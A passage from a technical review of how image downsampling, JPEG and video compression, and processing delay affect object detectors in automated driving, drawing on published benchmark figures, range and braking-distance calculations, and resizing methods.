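|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable road users | 640 | 45.9% | 26.1% |
| Vulnerable road users | 320 | 30.3% | 17.6% |
| Distant drones | 1920 | 82.2% | 50.4% |
| Distant drones | 640 | 54.3% | 28.8% |

The smaller input reduced mAP50 by about a third in both cases. For the drones, the stricter score fell further, by 43%, which is consistent with the detector still finding many of them but placing its boxes less precisely.

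Overall scores like these don't show which objects the detector lost. The pinhole model gives a rough idea. If a detector needs an object to be at least *n* pixels wide, it can find one of width *W* up to a distance of

$$Z_{\max} = \frac{f\,W}{n}$$

where *f* is again the focal length in pixels. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) gives the width of a traffic light as 30.5 centimetres. Suppose the detector needs eight pixels. With the 3840-pixel example camera it could then find the light from 127 metres away. If the image shrinks to 1280 pixels in width, the range falls to 42 metres, and at 640 pixels it is 21 metres.

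Real detectors fail gradually as objects get smaller, but their range should still shrink roughly in proportion to the image width. The effect on mean AP depends on the test set. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels will cause little drop in mean AP if most of the labelled traffic lights are within 20 metres, but a large drop if most are between 20 and 130 metres away. A small drop in mean AP is therefore weak evidence that the smaller image is good enough for driving.

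Detectors struggle at long range even without downsampling. *Foundation4D* (2026), which describes a perception model for autonomous vehicles, reports an mAP for the five main classes of 52% within 64 metres and 11% between 108 and 200 metres. Resolution is only one possible reason for the gap, since distant objects are also more often hidden behind others and their depth is harder to estimate. The same model scored 38% over the full range, so a single average can obscure a large drop at long distances.

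Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, tested how image resolution affects driving in the simulator CARLA, using a network that produces steering, throttle and brake commands directly from a camera image. When they reduced the image to three-quarters of its width and height, the simulated car ran more red lights but left its lane about as often as before. They attribute the difference to the small size of traffic lights. A lane marking is long and passes close to the car, so much of it remains visible at lower resolution.

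The experiment was small, with 12 runs per configuration. The network was also trained first at full image size and then for a shorter period at the reduced size, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the pattern matches the range formula's prediction, and it appeared after a fairly modest reduction.

### Five ways to resample

For a given output size, the resampling method seems to matter much less. In *Evaluation of Interpolation Methods for Image Downsampling in Automotive Computer Vision*, Geever, Brophy and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on images downsampled by nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic, area and Lanczos resampling, the last of which weights a wide neighbourhood of old pixels, some of them negatively, to keep edges sharp. In most cases the methods differed by less than 2% in AP50. The exception was RT-DETR, a real-time transformer-based detector, which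 was much more sensitive to the resampling method.

This supports using anti-aliasing as a defence. Area averaging is the resizing method that best resists image-scaling attacks, and switching to it should reduce most detectors' accuracy only slightly, if at all. Lohn's classifier lost about two points on clean images when he turned on anti-aliasing, but he had not retrained it. Anyone using RT-DETR would have to test the switch first.

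The choice of resizer could still matter for two reasons. Geever and colleagues trained on the downsampled images, which lets a detector adapt to each method. A network trained with one library's resizer and installed in a car with another's cannot adapt in this way. AP on separate images also averages over where objects fall on the pixel grid. A thin post that flickers in and out of a nearest-neighbour video could therefore score about the same as one that stays faintly visible, although the two would produce quite different inputs for software that tracks objects from frame to frame.

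### Mild compression

The cleanest measurement on driving images comes from the Zenseact dataset. Alibeigi and colleagues trained the detector Faster R-CNN three times on lossless PNG files and three times on JPEG versions of the same frames, then tested all six models on the PNG files.

| Objects | AP, trained on PNG | AP, trained on JPEG | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30.23 | 30.02 | 0.7% |
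| Small | 7.23 | 7.14 | 1.2% |
| Large | 51.23 | 50.95 | 0.5% |
| Vehicles | 42.41 | 42.26 | 0.4% |
| Pedestrians | 22.32 | 22.08 | 1.1% |

The overall difference in accuracy is tiny but probably real, since it is larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy fell by a slightly larger proportion for small objects and pedestrians than for large objects and vehicles, although the gap for small objects is not much larger than the variation between runs.

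Because the test images were lossless, the experiment measures the effect of training on JPEG files, not the effect of compressing the car's own camera stream. The table also shows a weakness of mean AP as a safety measure. The detector scored seven times as high on large objects as on small ones. With a score that low on small objects, a system could stop detecting them altogether and its mean AP might not fall much.

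*OASIS* (Wan, Park and Seok, 2026) compresses the detector's input instead. It models an image sensor that applies JPEG's cosine transform in analogue circuits and discards the coefficients for the finest detail in each 8×8 block. A controller adjusts the number discarded from frame to frame. On the driving dataset BDD100K, with an average compression of 5.3 times, the mAP50 of the driving network YOLOP fell from 76.5% to 76.0%, and its recall from 89.2% to 88.8%. A ratio of 5.3 means keeping about 12 of the 64 coefficients in each block, so most of the fine detail contributed very little to detection on this benchmark.

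Mild compression may even help slightly. On DanceTrack, a set of videos of dancers, Wan and colleagues found that tracking was marginally better at 3.1-fold compression than with no compression. They suggest that the sensor removed high-frequency noise along with the detail.

### Why the loss is slight at first and then steep

The most detailed figures for plain JPEG are older and come from everyday photographs. *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression* (Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2020) tested Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC 2007 at six quality settings, then retrained it on images compressed at each of the five lower settings.

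The table lists their results alongside a calculation for one faint edge. Suppose the left half of an 8×8 block is 10 grey levels brighter than the right half. The transform turns most of this edge into a single coefficient of about 36. The second column shows libjpeg's rounding step for that coefficient, and the third shows the coefficient's value after decoding.

| JPEG quality | Rounding step | Faint edge, originally 36 | mAP, original training | mAP, retrained |
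|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 36 | 0.703 | – |
| 75 | 6 | 36 | 0.686 | 0.694 |
| 50 | 11 | 33 | 0.666 | 0.692 |
| 15 | 37 | 37 | 0.545 | 0.647 |
| 10 | 55 | 55 | 0.442 | 0.627 |
| 5 | 110 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.559 |

At quality 15 the original detector had lost 22.5% of its mAP, and at quality 5 it had lost 73.4%. These are shares of the score at quality 95, not percentage points. (Poyser and colleagues describe their mAP as an average over overlap limits from 0.5 to 0.95, but 0.703 is much more typical of AP50 for this detector on these pictures.)

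The quality scale exaggerates the bend in the curve but doesn't create the bend. Lowering quality from 95 to 50 makes the rounding steps about ten times as large and reduces mAP by 0.037. Lowering it from 50 to 5 makes the steps about ten times as large again and reduces mAP by 0.479.

The faint edge helps explain this. The weaker coefficients that keep it sharp are gone by quality 15, so the edge blurs before it vanishes. Its main coefficient survives down to quality 10, where rounding makes it too strong, and then disappears. An edge ten times as strong would still be there at quality 5. Mild compression mostly removes detail that the detector doesn't need, but strong compression starts to remove the outlines of low-contrast objects, such as a person in dark clothes against a dark road.

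Strong compression also adds structure that was not in the scene. At quality 5, the average brightness of a block can change only in steps of 20 grey levels, compared with steps of two at quality 50. A smooth road surface then breaks into flat squares with visible borders, and a network trained on clean images may treat those borders as real edges.

AP also understates some of the early damage, because it depends only on how the predictions rank by confidence. If compression lowered every confidence score by the same amount, AP would not change, but a car that ignores predictions below a fixed confidence would miss more objects. Poyser and colleagues saw signs of this at strong compression, where the detector found fewer objects and was less confident about the ones it did find, although it still classified them correctly.

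Reich, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs*, found an even steeper drop. They tested versions of Faster R-CNN and of DETR, an older transformer-based detector, on the COCO dataset of everyday photographs. At JPEG qualities below 5, mAP fell to less than 5% of its value without compression. They had first resized the pictures to 480×640 pixels, which leaves fewer compression blocks on each object and may explain part of the steeper drop. They also scored the detectors against their own predictions on the uncompressed pictures. This measures how much compression changes the output, so a mistake that disappeared after compression would still count as a loss.

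In that study, image classifiers stayed fairly stable down to a JPEG quality of about 30, while detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel) models began to lose accuracy at much higher quality settings. Reich and colleagues conclude that JPEG preserves the overall content of a picture but distorts it locally. Local distortion matters more to a detector, which has to identify and locate each object, than to a classifier, which can combine evidence from the whole picture. *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022) reports that an earlier test of nine detectors by Gandor and Nalepa also found that JPEG reduced detectors' accuracy more than classifiers'. The small losses reported for classifiers in the purification experiments, such as the three points in *SHIELD* at quality 50, therefore probably understate the loss to expect in a car.

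Compression to quality 60 was enough to make a segmentation network label parts of the pavement and some poles as fence in one picture from Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly European city streets. At quality 20, the network mislabelled large areas, including road, although the picture still looked much like the original to a person.

### Which objects disappear first

When compression lowers a detector's score, the detector could be missing real objects or reporting false ones. Wan and colleagues separated these errors by running the YOLOX detector on MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos filmed with fixed and moving cameras, after compressing the videos with the H.264 codec.

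| Compression | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| 2 times | 73.0% | 80.9% |
| 5.5 times | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| 10 times | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| 20 times | 63.9% | 80.8% |

Compression barely changed precision, so almost all of the lost accuracy came from missed people. The detector missed 36% of people at 20-fold compression, compared with 27% in the original video. For a car, missing a pedestrian is worse than a false alarm because it may cause a collision rather than needless braking.

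The controller in *OASIS* can overlook objects lost to compression. A car on the road has no human annotations to check against, so the controller uses the detector's average confidence over the objects it has found. Wan and colleagues justify this by showing that confidence closely follows precision, but compression leaves precision unchanged while recall falls. Suppose a frame contains two cars, each detected with a confidence of 0.9, and a faint pedestrian at 0.4. If compression erases the pedestrian, the average rises from 0.73 to 0.9, and the controller would treat the rise as room to compress harder. The loss was limited in their tests on MOT17, where recall fell to 70.8% at an average compression ratio of 5.5, compared with 71.7% for ordinary H.264 at the same ratio.

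Studies of remote driving, where the car sends its video to a distant computer, report accuracy losses for each class of object. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (Zhang, Sleder and colleagues, 2026) applied Motion JPEG compression to images from nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras around the car. It tested BEVFusion, a 3D object detector, without retraining, using only the camera images. AP fell for every class as compression increased, and most for pedestrians and motorcycles. The test used only 81 moments of driving, so the ranking of the classes is less certain than the general decline.

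*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports a more extreme case. Compression with the H.265 codec (also called HEVC) cut the data rate from 88 to 4.9 megabits per second but greatly reduced detection accuracy. At low H.265 quality, bicycles became nearly undetectable.

Pedestrians and two-wheelers have thin parts that produce mostly fine-detail coefficients, which have the largest rounding steps. These objects also cover fewer blocks. A nearby car 160 pixels wide and 120 tall fills 300 blocks, so the detector can lose many of them and still find the car, whereas a distant cyclist measuring 16 by 24 pixels fills only six. Small bounding boxes also fail the overlap test more easily.

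Part of the accuracy loss comes from training networks only on clean images. *Robust Deep Neural Object Detection and Segmentation for Automotive Driving Scenario* (Fischer, Blum and colleagues, 2021) shows a heavily compressed street picture in which a network trained this way misses the small objects. A network also trained on compressed images finds them, so the picture still contains the information needed to detect them.

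### What retraining recovers

A detector can lose accuracy on compressed images because compression removed information or because the images look unlike its training data. Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to separate these causes in *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?* They measured the accuracy of a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on original and compressed COCO images, then trained it further on compressed images and measured it again. If the extra training restored some accuracy, the information needed for that accuracy must still have been in the compressed images. They also gave the original detector the same amount of extra training on original images, to rule out longer training alone as the cause of the gain.

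They compared two conventional codecs, WebP and BPG, with two learned ones. At 0.1 bits per pixel, which is extreme compression, the learned codecs at first cost 10 points of mAP or more. Retraining reduced the loss to less than 5 points. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the better learned codec brought the retrained detector to 42.0, compared with 42.5 on the original files, which were more than ten times as large. (Those originals were already JPEG files, so the baseline was not free of compression either.)

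The ranking of the codecs also depended on the task. BPG reduced classification accuracy the least, but it reduced detection accuracy much more than the learned codecs did. Even a detector retrained for BPG scored lower on BPG images than an unadapted detector did on images from the learned codecs. An engineer who chose a codec for a car based on classification results could easily pick the wrong one.

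Fischer and colleagues repeated the idea on 500 driving images from Cityscapes, each 2048×1024 pixels. They compressed each image separately with the codec VVC, the successor to HEVC, at quantization parameters (QP) from 22 to 47. Every increase of 6 in QP doubles the rounding steps. They first trained Faster R-CNN on clean images and then fine-tuned it on compressed ones. Fine-tuning raised its AP, weighted by how common each class is, by an average of 3.68 points over the four mildest settings. The fine-tuned network needed 48% fewer bits to reach the same accuracy. It had also trained for longer than the network they compared it with, which could explain part of the gain.

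Retraining a detector on compressed images helps even when the test images use a different codec. Faster R-CNN gained 2.0 points on VVC images after training on a mixture of clean and JPEG2000 images, and 3.1 points after training on a mixture of clean and VVC images, so about two-thirds of the benefit carried over from JPEG2000 to VVC. A car company could probably get much of the benefit by retraining before it chooses a codec.

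The experiments disagree about whether training on compressed images harms performance on clean ones. In Fischer and colleagues' tests, the network trained only on clean images did best on uncompressed input. Alibeigi and colleagues also found a tiny disadvantage for training on JPEG images. *The data conundrum* reports the opposite for vehicles in 1,950 frames from the KITTI driving dataset. Among Faster R-CNN detectors retrained on Motion JPEG video of different sizes, the one retrained on video compressed to 7% of its original size did better than the one retrained on uncompressed video at every compression level tested, including no compression.

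The Zenseact result deserves more weight because it comes from a much larger dataset and repeated training runs, whereas the KITTI experiment trained one network for each compression level. The KITTI experiment also used so few frames that compression may have helped by keeping the network from memorising fine detail. The KITTI study is more useful for finding the compression level at which accuracy starts to drop. A detector retrained on uncompressed video lost little accuracy until the data fell below about 10% of their original size. The test covered only vehicles, and accuracy on smaller road users would probably drop at milder compression.

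### What it cannot recover

Training cannot teach a network to distinguish two scenes that compression has made identical. At quality 5, the block with the faint edge decodes to the same values as a plain grey block. A network may still infer that a person is there from the surrounding blocks or earlier frames, but not from that edge.

In Poyser and colleagues' experiments, retraining recovered only part of the accuracy lost to compression. At quality 10, mAP after retraining was 0.627, 10.8% below its starting value, and at quality 5 it was 0.559, 20.5% below. At each setting from quality 50 down, retraining recovered roughly 65 to 72% of the lost mAP. On the KITTI frames, video compressed to 2% of its original size gave worse results than any milder compression, regardless of how the network was trained. These remaining losses are upper limits on the unrecoverable loss, since a better network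 or longer training might recover more.

Retraining can also fail when the compressed video still contains useful information. Poyser and colleagues tested a system that recognises human actions in H.264 video by combining two networks, one that looks at single frames and one that looks at motion between frames. Under strong compression, the motion network classified 39% of the clips correctly before retraining and only 9% afterwards. Since it did better before retraining, the compressed video must still have contained useful information about motion. Action recognition is a different task from detection, but driving networks such as openpilot's also compare successive frames, so developers can't assume that retraining on compressed video will always help.

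Lost resolution is harder to make up for. In the drone experiment, the network trained and tested on 640-pixel images still scored 28 points of mAP50 below the one for 1920-pixel images. The simulated car in Weng and Yun's study ran more red lights at the smaller image size even after training at that size. Changing the detector's design helps only a little. Detectors look for objects on a grid laid over the image, and *Small Object Detection in Drone Aerial Imagery with LAF-YOLOv10* (2026) describes adding a finer grid so that small objects no longer fall within a single cell. This improved detection in 640-pixel aerial images, but using a larger image worked better for the same amount of computation.

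## How much time is saved, and what it is worth

Shrinking a camera frame saves less time than the reduction in computation would imply, and the saved time is useful only if the detector can still find objects far enough ahead. Compression doesn't change the number of pixels, so it doesn't reduce the detector's computation. Compressed frames are faster to send, but encoding and decoding them takes time.

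### Arithmetic and running time

A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small window of its input. With *H*×*W* output positions, a window of *k*×*k*, and *C*<sub>in</sub> input and *C*<sub>out</sub> output channels, it needs

$$H \cdot W \cdot k^2 \cdot C_{\text{in}} \cdot C_{\text{out}}$$

multiplications. Only *H* and *W* depend on the image size, which is why halving both sides cuts the work to a quarter.

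Transformers divide the image into *N* patches and, with full attention, compare every patch with every other. Halving the sides leaves a quarter of the patches and a sixteenth of the comparisons. But a transformer also processes each patch separately, and that work only falls to a quarter. A standard layer that describes each patch with *d* numbers needs about

$$12Nd^2 + 2N^2d$$

multiplications. With 16-pixel patches and *d* = 768, a 1280×640 image has 3,200 patches and needs about 38 billion multiplications per layer. At 640×320 there are 800 patches and the layer needs 6.6 billion. The saving is 5.8-fold, much closer to four than to sixteen.

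In *FOVEA*, Thavamani, Li and colleagues (2021) timed the Faster R-CNN detector on street video from the Argoverse-HD dataset, using a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. They trained the detector separately for each input size.

| Input size | Time per frame | AP | AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960×600 | 51 ms | 24.2 | 4.9 |
| 1440×900 | 87 ms | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| 1920×1200 | 135 ms | 33.3 | 16.8 |

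Processing a quarter of the pixels took 38% of the time. The three times are close to a fixed 23 ms plus 28 ms for every 960×600 pixels. Shrinking the image can't reduce the fixed part, so each further reduction saves less. By this formula, a 480×300 input would still take 30 ms.

The fixed part of the processing time dominates when images are small. *Edge Network-Assisted Real-Time Object Detection Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2020) measured 59 frames a second at 512×512 pixels and 200 at 64×64 on a V100, a data-centre graphics card. The smaller input has one sixty-fourth of the pixels, but the detector ran only 3.4 times as fast. Small models also gain less than large ones. *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026) tested recent models on orchard images. Reducing the input from 960×960 to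 640×640 pixels cut the pixel count 2.25-fold and the largest YOLO26 model's inference time about twofold, from 12.8 to 6.3 ms. The small model's time fell only from 3.0 to about 1.9 ms.

Shrinking an image saves inference time only if the network receives the smaller image. Zhang, Machida and Carnevali (2026), in *Input Resolution Matters*, ran the small detector YOLOv11n on a Jetson Orin NX, an embedded computer, with source images from 320 to 1024 pixels square. Inference took about 20 ms every time because the software first resized every image to 640×640. Preprocessing took 4.4 ms for the 320-pixel images, 6.9 ms for the 1024-pixel ones and 2.0 ms for those already at 640 pixels. In total, a 320-pixel image took about 28 ms and a 640-pixel image 26 ms, so supplying the smaller image made the detector slower. These figures exclude the time taken to load the source images and shrink them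 beforehand.

Better software can save more time than shrinking images. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports inference times of about 6 ms for a fruit detector on a desktop graphics card. NVIDIA's TensorRT, which optimises a trained network for particular hardware, cut this to 2.2 ms. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers reduced it to about 1 ms and changed the detector's mAP by at most 0.0011. Together, these changes made inference almost six times faster at the same image resolution, so they are worth trying before reducing resolution.

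### Scoring the detector against the present

Ordinary AP compares a detector's boxes with the frame it was given, however long it took. By the time the boxes are ready, the road users have moved. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed streaming accuracy, which compares the boxes with the scene at the time they are used. At each frame time *t<sub>i</sub>*, the test takes the most recent output that the detector had finished before then, and compares it with the true boxes *y<sub>i</sub>* for that moment:

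$$L_{\text{streaming}} = L\big(\{(y_i,\ \hat y_{\varphi(t_i)})\}\big)$$

Here φ(*t*) identifies that latest output, and *L* can be any ordinary score, such as AP. If a detector runs continuously, each result is at least one running time old when it appears and about two running times old when the next one replaces it.

How much a delay matters depends on how objects move. Suppose a pedestrian half a metre wide crosses in front of a stationary camera at 1.5 metres a second. After a delay Δ*t*, the pedestrian has moved a fraction *s* = 1.5 × Δ*t* / 0.5 of their own width, and the old box overlaps the new one by (1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*). The pedestrian's distance from the camera doesn't affect the overlap, because their width and movement shrink in the same proportion in the image. After 111 ms the overlap falls below 0.5, so a box that was perfect when the camera took the picture counts as wrong.

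Li and colleagues tested detectors on Argoverse-HD, a dataset of 30-frame-per-second video with bounding boxes for every frame. Input scale is the width of the input image as a fraction of the original 1920 pixels.

| Detector | Input scale | Running time | Streaming AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Task Cascade, chosen for accuracy | 1.0 | 701 ms | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet, chosen for speed | 0.2 | 31 ms | 6.0 |
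| Mask R-CNN | 0.5 | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, better scheduling | 0.5 | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with forecasting | 0.5 | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same, with forecasting | 0.75 | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The most accurate detector scored 38.0 on the ordinary test but lost most of that score because of delay. The fastest one kept up with the camera, but its input images were too small for it to detect much. The best detector without forecasting used half-width images, although it was still too slow to process every frame. Moving its resizing and other preprocessing from the main processor to the graphics card saved 21 ms without losing any detail.

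With the improved scheduling, a detector that finishes just before a new frame arrives waits for that frame instead of starting on an image that is almost a frame old. Forecasting tracks each object across detections and predicts where its box should be now. This takes less than 2 ms and makes delay less harmful, which is why the best input scale rose from 0.5 to 0.75.

These results support moderate downsampling, but they are weak evidence about distant pedestrians. Mask R-CNN at half width had a streaming AP of 24.3 on large objects and only 1.0 on small ones, so the large objects largely determined which image size scored best. Streaming accuracy also measures how far a box is out of place, not how dangerous the error is. If a car approaches a stationary pedestrian 60 metres ahead at 50 km/h, a 100 ms delay makes the old box about 2% too small. That hardly lowers the score, but it leaves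 the car 1.4 metres less room to brake.

Faster detectors have since changed the trade-off. According to *StreamYOLO* (2022), raising the resolution does not widen the gap between ordinary and streaming accuracy as long as the detector finishes each frame before the next arrives. At 30 frames a second, the detector has 33 ms per frame, so the 26 ms that Zhang and colleagues measured would be fast enough, and shrinking the image to finish in 15 ms would gain nothing under this test. StreamYOLO trains the detector to predict the boxes for the next frame, which compensates for the remaining delay. *DaDe* (2022) points out that this method can fail badly when processing takes longer than one frame, because the detector can only predict one frame ahead.

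More recent work extends the idea to other sensors and tasks. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to 3D detection with several car cameras. *Bend the Clock* (2026) describes a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. The detector predicts where the boxes will be when its computation finishes. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) adapts the test to tracking in drone video, with frames so large that each takes seconds to process.

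### What JPEG costs in time

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether JPEG is fast enough to use as a defence. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared defences for driving detectors and found that JPEG raised processing time to 6.7 times that of the detector alone, which they attribute to encoding on the main processor. Mukta and colleagues measured 0.74 ms for JPEG, compared with 390 to 844 ms for their networks, and called the added time negligible.

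The 6.7 figure seems to include the detector's own pass, which leaves 5.7 times the detector's running time for JPEG. In the other study, JPEG took about 0.2% of the fastest network's time. Relative to the network, JPEG therefore took about 3,000 times as long in the first study as in the second.

Most of that gap comes from what each group compared JPEG with. Wu and colleagues' detector takes about 15 ms per image on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer. Mukta and colleagues ran their networks in Google Colab without a graphics card, and their fastest took about 26 times as long. Their images were also 224 pixels square instead of 640, so JPEG had an eighth as many pixels to encode. Together, the two differences account for a factor of about 210.

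If Wu and colleagues timed JPEG on the Xavier, it took roughly 85 ms, about 14 times the 6 ms that results from scaling the 0.74 ms up to their image size. A slower processor or inefficient code could explain the remaining difference, but neither study establishes the cause. JPEG doesn't have to be this slow on embedded hardware. Hawlader, Robinet and Frank (2023), in *Leveraging the Edge and Cloud for V2X-Based Real-Time Object Detection*, compressed 1280×1280 images on a Jetson Xavier NX, a smaller board. With heavy JPEG compression, it took 29 ms in total to encode, transmit and decode an image and detect the objects in it.

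Even 6 ms of JPEG processing would add 40% to the running time of a 15 ms detector. When JPEG is used only as a defence, no saving elsewhere offsets this added time. If the camera already compresses its video to send it over the car's network, the system already spends most of this time.

### Running the detector outside the car

Compression can save a lot of time when the image has to be sent out of the car. Hawlader and colleagues compared a small detector in the car with larger ones reached over a simulated 5G link. They trained three versions of YOLOv5 on images from the CARLA simulator and aimed for 20 results a second, or 50 ms each. The in-car detector took 640×640 images, and the remote one in the table took 1280×1280 images and ran on a V100. The last three columns of the table give AP50.

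| Set-up | Data per frame | Total delay | Pedestrians | Vehicles | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the car | – | 19.5 ms | 30% | 79% | 80% |
| Remote, uncompressed | 4.92 MB | 522 ms | 81% | 89% | 86% |
| Remote, JPEG quality 100 | 604 KB | 75 ms | 80% | 89% | 86% |
| Remote, JPEG quality 80 | 126 KB | 41 ms | 65% | 88% | 85% |
| Remote, JPEG quality 30 | 54 KB | 33 ms | 43% | 84% | 81% |
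| Remote, H.265, medium | 11 KB | 30 ms | 69% | 84% | 82% |
| Remote, H.265, low | 5 KB | 29 ms | 51% | 82% | 82% |

At the link's average speed of 114 megabits a second, an uncompressed frame takes about 345 ms to send, while a frame compressed at JPEG quality 80 takes about 9 ms. At that quality, the remote detector's AP for pedestrians is more than twice that of the detector in the car, but its results arrive 21 ms later. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.3 metres in that time.

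Most of that gain comes from resolution. A large model running on uncompressed 640×640 images reached only 36% on pedestrians, and each of those images takes about ten times as much data as a 1280×1280 frame at JPEG quality 80. For a given amount of data, it was therefore much better to compress a high-resolution image than to send a low-resolution one uncompressed.

The exact losses under strong compression are uncertain because the mAP in the paper's text doesn't match its figures for the three classes. At JPEG quality 30, the text gives an mAP of 58%, but the class figures average 69%. At quality 10, the text gives an mAP below 10%, but the class figures average 55%.

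The network simulation also assumes favourable conditions. The car stood still, no other cars shared the base station, and reaching the cloud took only 0.02 ms longer than reaching a computer 500 metres from the base station. Light in a fibre covers about 4 kilometres in that time. A data centre 500 kilometres away would add around 5 ms for the round trip, and a moving car would sometimes lose the connection. Hawlader and colleagues accept that the car still needs its own detector as a fallback.

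Kim and colleagues designed a system for cars that send images to a remote detector over poor connections. When the car estimates that a result won't arrive before the next frame, it makes a 64×64 thumbnail, finds the areas that stand out from their surroundings, and blanks out the rest of the full image before sending it. They report that over 99% of results arrived in time at 30 frames a second, with an mAP above 84% on the KITTI driving dataset. Their accuracy figures cover cars, vans, trucks and trams, but not pedestrians. A person in dark clothes against a dark background might not stand out in the thumbnail, and would then be blanked out of the image sent to the detector.

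### Braking distance and detection range

Suppose that resizing a frame from 1280 to 640 pixels wide saves 50 ms. At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres a second, so it could start braking 0.7 metres earlier. The resizing also halves the detection range. With the 60° example camera and a detector that needs a pedestrian to be at least 20 pixels tall, the range for a person 1.7 metres tall is

$$Z_{1280} = \frac{1108 \times 1.7}{20} \approx 94\ \text{m}, \qquad Z_{640} = \frac{554 \times 1.7}{20} \approx 47\ \text{m}$$

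For a pedestrian who is in plain view throughout, resizing gains 0.7 metres but loses 47. The car takes 3.4 seconds to drive 47 metres, so no realistic saving in computing time could make up for the loss.

Range is only valuable if the car needs it, however. The distance a car needs to stop is

$$D = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. The table assumes a delay of half a second and hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared.

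| Speed | Travel in 50 ms | Stopping distance | Within 47 m? | Within 94 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.4 m | 9 m | yes | yes |
| 50 km/h | 0.7 m | 21 m | yes | yes |
| 80 km/h | 1.1 m | 46 m | barely | yes |
| 100 km/h | 1.4 m | 69 m | no | yes |
| 120 km/h | 1.7 m | 96 m | no | no |

At 50 km/h, the smaller image still gives enough range for an emergency stop, so the time saved can matter more than the lost resolution. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead, both image sizes show the child clearly, but a car that brakes 0.7 metres later will still be moving at about 11 km/h at the point where the other has stopped. Resolution matters more at higher speeds, on slippery roads, and when the car should brake gently. Stopping from 50 km/h at 2 metres per second squared takes about 55 metres in all, which is beyond the smaller image's range.

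The example simplifies several things. Some detectors would find figures shorter than 20 pixels. Many systems also wait for several detections before they brake. If a car requires three in a row and processes them one after another, a detector that is 50 ms faster per frame saves 150 ms, or 2.1 metres at 50 km/h. But some current detectors take less than 50 ms in total. Shrinking the input of the detector that Zhang and colleagues tested could save at most about 20 ms of inference, or less than 0.3 metres.

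A simulation by Wu and colleagues also suggests that short delays matter little at low speeds. The simulated car had to stop at a sign carrying an adversarial patch. With their defence on, it almost always stopped properly at 20 to 30 km/h, even when the detector slowed from 20 frames a second to between 5 and 10.

### Full resolution only where it helps

Distant road users usually appear in a small part of the picture, so a system can shrink the rest. The simplest method is a fixed crop. The software makes two 640×360 images from a 1280×720 frame, one by shrinking the whole view and the other by cutting out the centre at full resolution. Together they have half the pixels of the original, and the detector keeps its 94-metre range across the middle 32° of the view. openpilot similarly uses a narrow and a wide input image. However, a fixed crop can point in the wrong direction, for example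 on a sharp bend.

*FOVEA* instead stretches the interesting parts of the image and squeezes the others, like a magnifying glass that moves from frame to frame. It works on the two directions separately, so that boxes remain rectangular. For each column *x* of the small image, it reads the original image at the position

$$T^{-1}(x)=\frac{\int S(x')\,k(x',x)\,x'\,dx'}{\int S(x')\,k(x',x)\,dx'}$$

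*S* is high where the system expects objects, and *k* gives more weight to nearby positions. The reading positions shift towards areas where *S* is high, so those areas get more columns. After detection, the same formula converts the boxes back to the original image.

The best version computes *S* from the boxes detected in the previous frame. At 960×600, it raised AP from 24.2 to 28.1 and AP for small objects from 4.9 to 10.3. This is close to the accuracy of an ordinary 1440×900 input. Thavamani and colleagues put the added delay at about 2 ms, whereas the larger input adds 36 ms.

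Only 1.8 points of the paper's headline gain in streaming AP, from 17.8 to 23.0, came from the magnification. The rest came from a faster implementation and extra training. Magnifying the areas around earlier detections may also shrink a newly visible pedestrian elsewhere in the image to even fewer pixels. Magnifying the areas where objects typically appear in the training data avoids relying on earlier detections, but it doesn't always transfer well to another camera. When Thavamani and colleagues applied positions learned from Argoverse-HD to BDD100K, AP fell from 15.1 to 13.7.

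Sakib, Hu and Abdelzaher (2025), in *CSRAP*, cut the objects out altogether. Their system examines a whole frame only at intervals, such as every tenth one. In between, it estimates where each known object has moved, cuts out that region, resizes it and packs it with others into a small image called a canvas, which the detector processes in one pass. To decide how much to shrink each object and how often to check it, the system tries to keep the largest uncertainty low:

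$$U = \frac{w\,(t-t_{\text{last}})}{A(r)}$$

Here *w* reflects the object's importance and how quickly its position becomes uncertain, *t* − *t*<sub>last</sub> is the time since the last check, and *A*(*r*) is the expected accuracy after resizing by a factor *r*. With *w* = 1, checking a large car every frame at an accuracy of 0.6 gives an uncertainty of 1.7, while checking it every third frame at 0.9 gives 3.3, so frequent small images are better. If shrinking the image reduces the accuracy for a distant cyclist to 0.1, checking every frame gives an uncertainty of 10, so less frequent but sharper images are better.

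Sakib and colleagues report consistently higher mAP and recall than earlier methods of this kind, on a Jetson Orin Nano with video from Waymo's self-driving cars. The weak point is again objects that the system hasn't yet detected. If a pedestrian appears just after a full inspection, the next inspection may be a third of a second away at 30 frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres in that time.

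## Whether attacks on road objects survive distance, resizing and compression

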